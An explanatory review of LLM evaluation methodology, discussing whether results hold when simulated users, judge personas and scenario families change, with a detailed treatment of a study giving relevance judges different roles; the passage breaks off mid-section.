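# Testing whether LLM evaluation results hold across evaluator personas and scenario types

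## What it means for a result to hold across personas and scenarios

An evaluation of a large language model (LLM) is a test that supports a claim about the model's behaviour, such as that it gives unsafe medical advice in 3% of conversations, or does so less often than a rival. Evaluators cannot test every user and situation, so they choose some. Increasingly, they also use other language models to play the user or grade the answers. Each of these choices can change the result. A model that advises a confident user well may do worse with a confused one, and a grader told to think like a lawyer may fail answers that it would pass under a plainer instruction. A result holds across personas and scenarios if it would have been the same had the evaluators made different choices.

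A *persona* is a role or kind of person that a prompt gives to one of the language models in the evaluation. A *scenario family* is a group of test situations that share a theme, task or structure, such as medical advice or workplace sabotage.

### The parts of an evaluation, and where a persona enters

Every evaluation has a *tested model* (the model the evaluators want to make a claim about), a set of questions or situations, and a way to present them and score the answers. A traditional multiple-choice benchmark presents its questions as fixed text and scores the answers with an answer key. In many newer evaluations, a *simulated user* (a language model playing the part of a human user) converses with the tested model, and a *judge* (also a language model) scores or labels the transcript.

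In *CoReflect*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) built an evaluation with all of these parts. They wrote 30 personas and 40 scenarios, then had a model discard implausible pairs, such as a young student tutoring a senior engineer, which left 953 of the 1,200 possible pairs. For each pair, a simulated user holds a conversation of about seven turns with the tested model, and a judge rates the conversation from 1 to 5 on six criteria. Each persona describes how the user talks and what kind of answer the user likes. The simulated user and the judge receive both descriptions, but the tested model receives only the first, because a real chatbot would know something of its user's history but would have to work out the preferences. Changing the persona therefore changes the input to all three. The filtering also leaves personas with different mixes of scenarios, so two personas can differ in average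 score merely because one was given harder tasks.

Other studies give a persona to only one participant, and what a change in the result means depends on which one. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2026) gives it to the judge, which decides how relevant a document is to a search query while acting as, for example, a domain expert or a verifier of evidence. The documents and search systems stay the same, so any change in the scores comes from the judging. *Who's Asking?* (2025) gives the persona to the user by placing a first-person self-description before a factual question. The tested model reads that description, and its answer can change. Both are *evaluator personas* because they belong to the evaluating side. An *assigned persona* is one that the tested model itself adopts, as in *Personality, Role,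 and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), which runs models under 54 combinations of personality, role and style. A change in scores there shows how far a prompt can steer the model, but it doesn't show that the original measurement was fragile.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) gave details about the user first to the judge and then to the tested models. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money. To test whether the answers suited individual users, they had a judge score the same answers twice, once for a generic user and once with a specific user's profile. For highly vulnerable people, the score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") on a seven-point scale. They then moved details from the profiles into the questions to test whether the models would adapt their advice.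 Adding these details did not fully close the gap between the two scores.

### Levels, contrasts and rankings

A *level* is one score, a *contrast* is a difference between two conditions or two models, and a *ranking* is the order of several models. Any of these can stay the same while another changes.

In an invented example, two models, A and B, advise people, and a judge marks each conversation as a failure or not. With novice users and medical questions, A fails in 24% of conversations and B in 36%, so A ranks first and the contrast is 12 points. A stricter judge then fails ten more conversations in every hundred for both models. The levels rise to 34% and 46%, so the 24% figure for A no longer holds, but the contrast is still 12 points.

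Something close to this happens on multiple-choice benchmarks. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had a model reword some 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, five times each, and ran 34 models on the results. On MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models scored lower on the reworded questions. The ranking hardly changed, with Kendall's τ above 0.9 on every benchmark. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse, so 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation. The 34 models form 561 pairs, and a τ of 0.9 means about 28 of them are reversed. That is few, but it may matter to someone choosing between two models ranked next to each other. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) offers one mechanism.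 If all models have seen the test questions in training, all their scores rise, and only unequal exposure can change their order.

*AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of novelty in model outputs, counts a pair of prompt wordings as stable only if the rank correlation is at least 0.9 and the models' mean scores differ by no more than one point on average on a ten-point scale. The second condition is needed because a shift that all models share does not affect a rank correlation. One model, Mistral Large 4, averaged 5.16 under the original wording and as much as 7.97 under a paraphrase.

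Rankings can also be less stable than scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, varied how specific its prompts were. A typical model's overall score ranged over 0.034, compared with a gap of 0.242 between the best and worst models, yet τ between prompt variants was only 0.683. Models in the middle of the ranking have such similar scores that a change of 0.01 or 0.02 moves one past several others. In the invented case, a model C that fails in 25% of conversations would swap places with A after a tiny change in scores, and the swap wouldn't matter. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which ranks 21 judge models on three benchmarks, finds similarly close scores, but also a more serious problem, which is that the benchmarks measure somewhat different things. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on one and nineteenth on another.

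Better agreement on individual scores does not always bring more stable rankings. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave judges five wordings of the same instruction. On open-ended quality ratings, the wordings agreed poorly about individual answers (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.28, where 1 is perfect), but on one set of dialogues they ranked the four models in the same order (τ = 1.00). On the correctness of short factual answers, agreement was higher, at 0.47, but the ranking was much less stable. There τ was 0.18, which means that on average two or three of the six pairs of models were in reversed order, and GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third. A plausible reason is that four capable models score close together on such questions, as in the middle of the German table.

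Differences between groups of users are probably the findings least likely to hold across personas and scenarios. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) conveyed the same user personas to models in six ways, including a name, an explicit statement ("I am…") and an earlier conversation. The share of tests that showed a significant difference between groups ranged from 1 in 24, with names in the system prompt, to 20 in 24, with explicit statements in the user's message. Yet average results under the six cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. Large differences between questions dominate these correlations, so a gap of a few points between groups barely affects them.

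Evaluators sometimes make a weaker claim, that the direction of a contrast holds but not necessarily its size. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) does this after comparing results from different judges. The persona slightly raised domain correctness scores from Qwen and Gemini judges but lowered those from GPT and Claude judges. The paper therefore reports that effect as specific to its main judge and makes general claims only about effects whose sign stayed the same across judges. Kempermann and colleagues likewise trust the direction of their safety gap more than its size of two points.

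### A grid of cells

Evaluators now need to test the claim about A and B with more than one kind of user and more than one kind of question. Suppose they use novice, expert and sceptical users in medical and legal scenarios. Each combination of user and scenario is a *cell*. The table shows the gap in each cell, which is B's failure rate minus A's in percentage points. A positive gap means A failed less often.

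| User | Medical | Legal | Mean for this user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Sceptical | 8 | −6 | 1 |
| Mean for this family | 10 | 0 | 5 |

A fails less often than B by 5 points overall, but the whole lead comes from the medical scenarios. A breakdown by persona alone would not show this. It would show A ahead with all three kinds of user, which could make the lead seem more general than it is.

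An *interaction* is the extent to which an effect differs between personas or families. Here the gap differs by 10 points between families. Difficulty is a separate matter, because if legal questions were simply harder, both models would fail more often on them and the gap would stay the same. *CreditAudit* (2026) grades models on how much their scores fluctuate between prompt templates. To avoid confusing the two, it first averages the scores of all models under each template and recommends rewriting the set if any template is hard for every model.

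B overtakes A in the −6 cell, which covers sceptical users in legal scenarios, but most of this result follows from the row and column means. A's lead averages 5 points overall, 1 point with sceptical users and 0 in legal scenarios. If persona and scenario family effects merely added up, each cell would equal its row mean plus its column mean minus the overall mean, which gives 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 for this cell. The actual value is 2 points lower, and no other cell is further from its prediction.

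A *leave-one-out check* recomputes the finding with each persona or scenario family removed in turn. The mean gap is 3 points without the novices, 5 without the experts and 7 without the sceptics. It is 10 without the legal family and 0 without the medical family. The gap therefore remains when any one persona is removed but disappears without the medical scenarios. The pooled gap also depends on the share of scenarios in each family, which may not have been chosen deliberately. If three quarters of the scenarios were medical, the pooled gap would be 7.5 points, but the relevant gap for an operator running a legal help desk would still be 0.

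With two families, removing one leaves only the other, so the leave-one-out check repeats the bottom row of the table. With many families, the check can be too lenient. *The Right Fact, the Wrong Decision* (2026) compares two memory formats for scientific agents over 12 equally weighted scenario families. For the model Qwen3-14B, one format had an average advantage of 0.188, which stayed between 0.155 and 0.232 whichever family was removed, yet the advantage was positive in only 5 of the 12 families. A report that gives a leave-one-out range should therefore also give the number of families with a positive advantage. The check can also catch an overclaim. *ContextAdapt* (2026) removed its scenario templates one at a time and, as a result, attributed one of its overall differences to particular templates.

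*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies a much harsher removal test to rankings by searching for the few votes that affect them most. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, dropping 0.003% of the votes can change which model ranks first. This is a worst case, so it doesn't estimate the effect of losing votes at random, but it does suggest that the top two models are practically tied.

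### How much of the grid is noise

So far we have treated the gaps as exact. Suppose each model had 200 independent runs in each cell and failure rates near 30%. Each failure rate then has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error √2 times as large, or about 4.6 points.

The −6 is then 1.3 standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval from roughly −15 to +3, so it does not establish a reversal. If the true gap were zero for all three kinds of user in legal scenarios, at least one of the three cells would still be −6 or lower about a quarter of the time. In a large grid, at least one cell will nearly always look alarming by chance.

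Averages over several cells are less noisy than single cells. A family mean covers three cells and has a standard error of 2.6 points, and the difference between two family means has a standard error of 3.7. The 10-point gap between medicine and law is therefore about 2.7 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence of an interaction, provided the evaluators planned to compare these two families before they saw the data. The evidence about personas is weaker than it looked. The mean for sceptical users is 1 point with a standard error of 3.2, so there is almost no evidence that A leads with sceptics, as it would have to if it led with every kind of user. Even the drop from 9 points for novices to 1 for sceptics is only 1.7 standard errors.

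These calculations assume 200 independent results. If the evaluators instead ran 20 scenarios ten times each, the ten runs of one scenario would tend to fail together, and 4.6 points would understate the uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such clustered data. It also gives formulas for paired comparisons, where both models answer the same questions, so shared difficulty cancels out of the gap between their scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles clustering by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, instead of single paraphrases.

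The choice of judge and the wording of its prompt add error that more runs do not reduce. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, finds that the usual standard errors are 53 to 70% smaller than ones that include these sources. If the same correction applied to the invented grid, the difference between families would shrink from 2.7 standard errors to about 1. The correction may not apply in full, since the strictness of a judge that treats A and B equally cancels out of the difference. But many published comparisons lack even the simple calculation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

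### Stable and wrong

Suppose the legal gaps had also been 10 points, with small errors. The finding would hold across the whole grid but could still be false. If the judge mistakes long answers for careful ones, and A writes longer answers, every cell will have the same bias. A result is robust if it stays the same when the evaluators vary something that should not matter, but it is valid only if it measures what they say it measures.

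Lunardi and colleagues found that among models with up to 15 billion parameters, those that most consistently gave the same answer to all wordings of a question tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51). Among larger models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate (0.79). Some of the weak models may simply repeat one option whatever the question, which is not a useful kind of stability.

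Judges have a similar weakness. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests whether a judge's verdict stays the same when an edit doesn't affect the measured quality, and whether it changes when a small edit does. Judges that met a 0.90 threshold on the first requirement scored 0.945 on it but only 0.319 on the second. A robustness test with only harmless variations would pass all of these judges.

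A second LLM judge gives only limited support for a result. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* rescored its dialogues with a judge from another company and got similar results, but it describes this only as consistency between LLM judges, not as evidence that human readers would agree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) supports this caution. It found that, across 56 benchmarks, sharing an LLM judge predicted similar results better than testing the same concept did. When one judge scores every scenario family, some of the agreement between families may therefore come from the judge's scoring tendencies.

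Testing a result in new scenarios is sometimes a better check of its validity than repeating the original scenario. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested language models on classic psychology experiments. Llama 70B showed a conformity effect of 46% in the familiar version of one experiment, but 4% when the surface content changed. The paper interprets this drop as a sign of memorisation, which evaluators could have missed if they had only repeated the familiar version.

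### Answers that ought to differ

Some variation in a model's answers is correct. Weeber and colleagues note that extreme tiredness with nausea is a heart attack symptom for many women but may be no emergency for most men, so giving both the same advice could be a mistake. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark around such cases, with 16,000 questions. Half the questions call for treating two groups differently, such as whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, and half call for treating them alike. The first metric is the share of questions in the "differently" half on which the model picks the right group, so a model that ignores groups scores 0. The second works like precision and penalises a model for distinguishing between groups where it should not. Wang, Phan and colleagues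 also reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences.

Evaluators need an outside standard for which changes in the answers are warranted before they can call a change a failure of robustness. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a benchmark of medical triage, uses physicians' verdicts as that standard. It rewrites a case, for instance by changing the patient's gender, and keeps the comparison only if the physicians' majority verdict stays the same. The models' accuracy still dropped on the remaining cases, in most conditions by nearly as much as before this filtering. This is about as clean a measure of unwanted sensitivity as one can get, but it requires a panel of doctors. Using an LLM judge is cheaper, but the judge has to recognise, for example, that a preference belonged to another person or that the user has since changed it. *PersEvalBench*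 (2026) is meant to test this ability.

The same question applies to the invented grid, where A's lead shrinks from novices to experts to sceptics in both families. If the judge marks each answer by what that user needed, the decline is a real weakness of A with demanding users. If the judge applies a single standard of plain, cautious explanation, A may be ahead with novices only because it writes every answer for novices, and the judge would count a beginner's explanation given to an expert as a success.

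## Relevance judges given different roles

Researchers who compare search engines have dealt with disagreeing judges for decades, so search is a good field for studying how a judge's persona affects results. These researchers usually use a *test collection*, which consists of documents, queries, and labels that grade how relevant a document is to a query. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produces many test collections through TREC, a series of workshops to which research groups submit their search systems' output. The labels determine each system's score and therefore its rank.

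Human relevance labels are expensive, so researchers increasingly use labels from language models instead. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) cites several studies in which model labels were as accurate as human ones, and others which argue that model labels should not fully replace human judgments as the ground truth. Mohtadi and colleagues examine the narrower question of how much the outcome depends on the role the prompt gives a language model judge.

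### Nine judges in one model

The default judge in the study is UMBRELA, an existing prompt for grading relevance. In the other conditions, the researchers add one sentence before the prompt, "You are acting as" followed by a persona, and leave the rest unchanged. The five roles are shown here with personas for the query "should teachers notify parents about state testing?"

| Role | Who the judge is meant to be | Example |
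|---|---|---|
| Query-aligned | Someone close to the subject of the query | A single parent who campaigns for education reform |
| Domain expert | A specialist in the field of the query | A sociology professor who studies the humanities in science teaching |
| Orthogonal | Someone deliberately remote from the query | A designer of nightclub interiors |
| Evidence verification | An assessor who puts factual support and credible sources first | The same for every query |
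| Global assessor | A professional search-quality rater who follows standard guidelines | The same for every query |

The personas for the query-aligned, domain-expert and orthogonal roles come from two collections. PersonaHub contains short synthetic descriptions like the three in the table. USPersona, the paper's name for a set drawn from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas-USA, describes people only by lists of professional skills. Software picks the persona whose description is closest in meaning to the query for the query-aligned role, closest to the query's field for the domain expert, and far from the query for the orthogonal role. Using both collections for each of these roles gives six conditions, and the evidence role, the global assessor and the default judge bring the total to nine.

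Six models act as judge under all nine conditions, a larger and a smaller one from each of three families: GPT-4o and its mini version, Llama-3.1 with 70 or 8 billion parameters (70B and 8B), and Qwen-2.5 with 72 or 7 billion. All six date from 2024, which is old for a paper published in August 2026, so the size of the effects may not carry over to current judges. The researchers ran them at temperature 0, which removes most random variation between runs. The queries come from two TREC collections: DL20 has 54, mostly short and factual, and RAG24 has 86, which are longer and more open to interpretation.

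Every judge in every condition read the same GPT-4o summary of each document, about 80 tokens long, instead of the full text. This keeps the input constant and the cost down. But it probably handicaps the evidence role, because a summary that short can easily omit the sources and supporting details this judge is supposed to check.

### Measuring labels, rankings and single systems

A role can change many labels without changing the ranking of the search systems, or move one system far up or down a ranking that otherwise stays mostly the same. Mohtadi and colleagues therefore measure changes in the labels, in the overall ranking, and in the positions of individual systems.

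For labels they use Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two judges that corrects for chance. The plain version is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of items on which the judges agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. The study uses the quadratic-weighted version, which also takes into account how far apart two grades are. It can be written as

κ_w = 1 − (observed mean squared difference between grades) / (mean squared difference expected by chance).

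Suppose two judges grade 100 documents from 0 to 3, each uses every grade 25 times, and they disagree on 20 documents. Plain kappa is (0.80 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.73, regardless of how far apart the grades are. Quadratically weighted kappa (κ_w) accounts for that distance by comparing the observed mean squared difference between grades with the value expected by chance, which is 2.5 here. If all 20 disagreements are between grades 1 and 2, the observed value is 0.2 and κ_w is 0.92. If they are all between 0 and 3, the observed value is 1.8 and κ_w falls to 0.28. A high weighted kappa therefore means that large disagreements are rare, but small ones may still be common.

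The labels then give each search system a score, NDCG@10, which adds up the relevance of its first ten results, counts the higher positions more, and divides by the best possible total. Sorting the systems by this score gives a ranking for each judge. The study compares rankings with Kendall's τ. For n systems, with C pairs in the same order and D pairs reversed, the formula is

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

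Every pair counts equally in τ, so a swap of the two worst systems costs as much as a swap of the two best. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives more weight to the top. Let A_d be the share of systems that the two rankings have in common among their first d places. Then

RBO = (1 − φ) × Σ φ^(d−1) × A_d, summed over d = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

With φ = 0.9, as in the study, the first ten depths carry about 65% of the weight.

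The rank shift, Δr, measures the change for a single system. It is the system's rank under a role minus its rank under the default judge, so a negative value means the system moved up. Averaging a system's absolute shifts over all roles gives its sensitivity, and averaging them over systems shows how disruptive a role or judge model is.

An invented example with four systems shows how the measures differ. The default judge ranks them A, B, C, D, and two roles produce different orders.

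| Order under the role | Pairs reversed | τ | Shifts of A, B, C, D | Mean absolute shift | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A, D | A–B, A–C | (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33 | +2, −1, −1, 0 | 1 | 0.855 |
| A, D, B, C | B–D, C–D | (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33 | 0, +1, +1, −2 | 1 | 0.928 |

(RBO here treats the rankings as identical beyond fourth place.) τ and the mean shift are the same in both cases, but RBO is lower in the first because the winner drops to third. System B moves up one place under one role and down one under the other. Its signed shifts would average zero, so the study uses absolute values, which give a sensitivity of 1.

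The study compares rankings with those from human labels, but it measures rank shifts from the default judge's ranking. A large shift therefore isn't necessarily a change for the worse. Two roles can also disagree with each other even when both agree well with the human ranking. If each has a τ of 0.93 with the human ranking, the τ between them could be as low as 0.86.

### What the roles changed

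Most of the larger judges assigned labels close to their default ones. The roles made them somewhat stricter or more lenient but seldom changed a label from relevant to irrelevant. GPT-4o departed further from its default labels than the other large models, especially on RAG24 with the evidence and global-assessor roles. The small Llama and Qwen models' labels varied most.

These changes did not reliably bring the judges' labels closer to the human labels. The skill-based domain persona improved Llama-3.1-70B's agreement with the human labels, compared with its default version, on 70% of the DL20 queries. No role improved GPT-4o's agreement on more than 26% of the RAG24 queries. For Llama-3.1-8B, no role improved agreement on more than 9% of the DL20 queries, and the global-assessor role did not improve it on any.

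The table shows how well the DL20 rankings from the two Llama judges agree with the human ranking.

| Condition | Llama-3.1-70B τ | Llama-3.1-70B RBO | Llama-3.1-8B τ | Llama-3.1-8B RBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default judge | .932 | .708 | .902 | .648 |
| Query-aligned, PersonaHub | .935 | .715 | .707 | .393 |
| Query-aligned, USPersona | .946 | .707 | .741 | .613 |
| Domain expert, PersonaHub | .939 | .736 | .814 | .652 |
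| Domain expert, USPersona | .944 | .742 | .815 | .457 |
| Orthogonal, PersonaHub | .938 | .736 | .849 | .655 |
| Orthogonal, USPersona | .911 | .699 | .716 | .348 |
| Evidence verification | .938 | .716 | .627 | .542 |
| Global assessor | .936 | .735 | .721 | .393 |

The large judge's τ stays between .911 and .946. The small judge's τ is .902 with the default prompt, but every role lowers it, and the evidence role lowers it to .627. DL20 has 59 systems, which form 1,711 pairs. The small judge puts about 84 of these pairs in the opposite order from the human ranking at a τ of .902, and about 319 at .627. Validating it with only the default prompt would not have revealed this drop.

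The two domain-expert conditions for Llama-3.1-8B have nearly the same τ (.814 and .815), but their RBO is .652 and .457. Both match the full human ranking about equally well, but the second matches the top of it much less closely. On DL20, GPT-4o's evidence role has a lower τ than its default (.894 against .937) but a higher RBO (.876 against .698).

RBO is surprisingly low even for judges with an excellent τ. If the best system in the human ranking fell to last place and the others kept their order, RBO would still be about .74, so values near .70, which are common on DL20, require more than one top system to be misplaced. On RAG24, the RBO values for Llama-3.1-70B fall into two groups. The default judge and the PersonaHub orthogonal role give about .64, and the other seven conditions give .98 or more, while τ ranges only from .900 to .958. Probably the same few top systems are nearly tied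 and change order together, since a gradual loss of agreement would hardly leave such a gap. If so, which system ranks best on RAG24 depends on the role, even for a judge whose τ changes little.

In this case the roles mostly improved agreement with the human ranking, since all eight have a higher τ than the default. Llama-3.1-70B still has the second-largest mean rank shift on RAG24, 2.21 places, because the study measures shifts from the default. Reporting only the shifts would have made the model look unreliable, even though most of the movement was towards the human ranking.

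### Which systems moved

Averaged over the six judges, a role moved a DL20 system by between 1.46 places (the domain expert from USPersona) and 2.31 places (the orthogonal role from USPersona). Much of this movement comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which moved systems by 5.19 places on average (95% interval 4.60 to 5.79) and produced the largest single jump, 32 places out of 59. The next most sensitive judge, Qwen-2.5-7B, averaged 2.15 places, and Llama-3.1-70B averaged only 0.80. Leaving out Llama-3.1-8B lowers the overall mean from 1.94 to 1.29 places on DL20 and from 1.99 to 1.55 on RAG24.

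Size explains only part of the difference between judges. Changing the judge's role shifted system rankings more with GPT-4o than with the smaller GPT-4o-mini on both collections (1.56 against 1.10 places, and 1.80 against 0.99). Llama-3.1-70B was the steadiest judge on DL20 but not on RAG24. Larger or newer judges tend to be insensitive to their role, but given these results, one can't assume that a particular judge will be.

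Mohtadi and colleagues conclude that the source of the personas matters less than the role. This is true on average, since mean shifts differ by only 0.1 to 0.2 places between the two sources, compared with 0.4 to 0.7 between the most and least disruptive of the three roles. But the effect of a role also depends on the source. On DL20, the orthogonal role is the least disruptive of the three with PersonaHub descriptions, at 1.67 places, but the most disruptive of all with USPersona skill lists, at 2.31. A conclusion about this role drawn from one source alone would therefore be wrong for the other. The paper gives confidence intervals for the judge models but not for the individual roles, and it computes them by resampling systems, not queries, so it is hard to tell how many of these smaller differences would hold for a new set of queries.

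On DL20, three of the most displaced systems were bigIR-DCT-T5-F, pash_r1 and fr_pass_roberta, which all rank results with neural networks. They moved by 3.7 to 4.2 places on average and by as many as 27. The most displaced RAG24 systems came from two families, iiia_standard and ielab, which combine retrieval with text generation. They moved by 4.3 to 8.8 places on average. The researchers assigned these system types afterwards, from descriptions of the systems, and use them only to interpret the pattern. I would not read much into the types, because they may be common among the submissions, and a system whose score is close to its neighbours' will move easily whatever its design.

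The direction of the movements is more informative about what the roles do. If a role changed what every judge valued in a document, the same systems should rise or fall under all six judges. On DL20 this happened in only 7 of 472 combinations of system and persona condition, and on RAG24 no system moved consistently in one direction. If every system had gone up or down at random under each judge, all six would have agreed in one case out of 32, or about 15 of 472. The true chance figure is lower, since many systems did not move at all under the steadier judges. The clearest exception is fr_pass_roberta, which rose under both orthogonal conditions with every judge, by more than four places on average.

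### A lenient grader

Relevance has no answer key, so it is hard to say which role produced the better labels. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested judge personas on problems that do have one, in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge receives the question, the reference answer and a student model's solution, then labels the solution correct or incorrect. A program checks that label by comparing the final answers. Five small models, from 4 to 14 billion parameters, judged 64,824 solutions under each of six personas and with no persona.

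In the lenient condition, the prompt describes a supportive teacher who gives partial credit and forgives minor errors. When Llama-3.1-8B had to answer in a single word, this persona lowered its accuracy by 10.2 points, from 86.8% to 76.6%. Qwen3-14B lost 0.11 points, about one standard error. The Llama model began to accept wrong answers that came with plausible reasoning. Laddha and colleagues say the criterion changed from whether the answer was correct to whether the attempt was reasonable.

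Llama-3.1-8B is also the least steady judge in the search study, but it was sensitive to one particular instruction rather than weak in general. It lost only 0.1 points under the strict persona and gained 0.3 under the logic persona. Other models can be sensitive too, and to instructions other than leniency. Phi-4-mini lost 1.4 points under the strict persona when it gave one-word verdicts, but 11.9 when it could reason at length first, because it began to reject correct answers. Longer reasoning also widened the spread across personas for Phi-4, from 0.55 to 1.36 points, but narrowed it for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

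Laddha and colleagues measure robustness as the difference in accuracy between the best and worst personas, which excludes the condition without a persona. For Qwen3-4B with one-word verdicts, this difference is 1.39 points. Every persona, from strict to lenient, raised the model's accuracy by 0.8 to 2.2 points compared with no persona. Adding any of these system prompts seems to have helped this model a little, but the robustness measure doesn't capture that improvement.

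The prompts also conflict. The basic judging instruction says to compare the final answers and ignore the reasoning, while the lenient persona calls for partial credit for partly correct reasoning, even though the judge can give only two verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B may have followed the persona while Qwen3-14B followed the basic instruction. Laddha and colleagues suggest that the stronger models have an internal standard of correctness that surface wording does not override. Those models may instead give little weight to the system message when a more specific instruction follows it. The difference doesn't affect an evaluator who wants correct marks, but it matters to one who wants to give a judge a new standard, because a judge that ignores the lenient persona might also ignore a persona that the evaluator needs it to follow.

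Leniency also affects comparisons between models. The two student models in SLMJURY solved 82.3% and 63.3% of the problems on average, a gap of 19 points. A judge that accepted every correct answer and 40% of the wrong ones (a hypothetical rate) would report 89.4% and 78.0%. The gap would shrink to 11.4 points because the weaker student has more wrong answers that the judge could accept. If the judge accepted one student's style of error more often than the other's, the ranking could also change.

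### Noise or a different standard

People with different backgrounds may grade the same document differently, and we don't usually call this an error. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested how much such differences matter. NIST used 14 assessors in all, and each query in a TREC collection had labels from its original assessor and two others. The overlap between two assessors is the number of documents both call relevant divided by the number at least one calls relevant. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) reports an overlap of only 0.42 for one alternative assessor and 0.49 for the other. These figures overstate agreement because the re-judged sample contained too many documents that the original assessor had found relevant. The same paper estimates overlaps of 0.30 and 0.35 for the full pool.

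Yet the rankings of the search systems barely changed. The average τ between rankings from different sets of judgments was .938, and NIST reports similar results for other queries, effectiveness measures and types of assessor. This is probably because people disagree mostly about borderline documents and each system's score is averaged over many queries. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) repeated the exercise on a newer collection, TREC DL'19, with two further annotators per query, and again found low agreement and stable rankings. It also scored the human annotators as if they were search systems. The labels could no longer meaningfully separate the best systems from the people, which suggests that one assessor's labels cannot settle the order at the top of a ranking.

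Judging by the human figure, Llama-3.1-70B's τ of .911 to .946 on DL20 is about what one would expect from replacing one qualified person with another. Llama-3.1-8B's .627 is far lower. The comparison is rough because Voorhees used a different collection and ranked the systems by a different effectiveness measure.

Voorhees's finding is also less reassuring for personas than for human assessors. In that study, each assessor handled only some of the queries, so one person's peculiarities affected only part of the average. An evidence or global-assessor role applies to every query, so any bias it causes can accumulate. The direction of the bias matters too. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* describes simulations by Carterette and Soboroff in which assessors who were too ready to call documents relevant disrupted the rankings, while overly cautious ones did not. A plausible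 explanation is that relevant documents are rare. In that paper's estimates for the TREC collection, the original assessors found 8.2% of documents relevant. A judge who wrongly accepts 5% of the rest adds 4.6 false positives per 100 documents, more than half the number of relevant documents, whereas wrongly rejecting 5% of the relevant documents removes only 0.4.

Much of what Mohtadi and colleagues observed looks to me more like noise than a different standard of relevance. The global assessor role tests this best because it is supposed to describe an ordinary professional rater, which is close to what a default relevance judge already is. A model that responded only to the content of a role should hardly react to it, but Llama-3.1-8B's τ on DL20 fell from .902 to .721, and GPT-4o's RBO fell from .698 to .555, its lowest value under any condition. Qwen-2.5-72B also agreed better with the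 human labels on 74% of DL20 queries when given the orthogonal role, a person with unrelated skills. Irrelevant expertise shouldn't improve relevance judgments, so the improvement probably came from an incidental effect of the added words, such as a change in strictness.

Some roles are still justified by how the results will be used. A company whose search results feed a medical assistant has good reason to prefer well-supported documents, and if a judge told to value evidence ranks the systems differently, that may be the ranking the company needs. Roles also seem to help more on tasks with no fixed answer. In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024), panels of five GPT-4-Turbo jurors decided which of two chatbot answers was better. Giving the jurors personas raised agreement with human verdicts by 5.7 points on subjective tasks such as writing and ethics, but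 by only 0.5 on objective ones such as coding and mathematics. This split should be treated with some caution because the paper reports accuracy with personas of about 81% on both kinds of task but 85.1% on the whole benchmark.

However, the choice of personas mattered little. Random sets of five averaged 85.9% accuracy and a carefully chosen set reached 86.1%, compared with 82.7% for jurors without distinct personas. If each persona had contributed its own expertise, the choice should have mattered more. The variety itself may have helped by making the jurors less likely to repeat one another's mistakes.

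To tell whether a role changes the judge's standard or only adds noise, one would need to reword the role several times and see whether the changes in ranking persist. Repeating the test with other judge models, as Mohtadi and colleagues did, also helps. They compare every role with the ordinary TREC labels, which came from assessors who were not told to put credible sources first. A judge told to prioritize evidence would therefore lose agreement with those labels whenever it rejected a relevant but poorly supported document, even if it followed its instructions perfectly. Only labels from human assessors given the same instructions could show whether the model had applied the new standard or merely departed from the old one.

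## Bias and accuracy findings when the user is described differently

A judge's persona affects only the scoring, but a description of the user can change the model's answers. Auditors use such descriptions to look for bias. They might ask a model the same health question as a man and as a woman, then compare the advice. The text that indicates who is asking is called a *cue*. One auditor might write "I am a woman", while another signs the message with a woman's name. If the two cues give different results, a finding that the model treats men and women differently applies only to the cue that produced it.

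### Ten personas and six cues

Weeber and colleagues ran a large-scale comparison of cues that convey a persona to the model. They used three kinds of cue, each in two forms. Each of their ten personas has one attribute: a gender (male, female or non-binary), a race or ethnicity (Asian, Black, Hispanic or White) or an age band (18–34, 35–54, or 55 and over). In the table, the system prompt is the operator's text that comes before the user's message.

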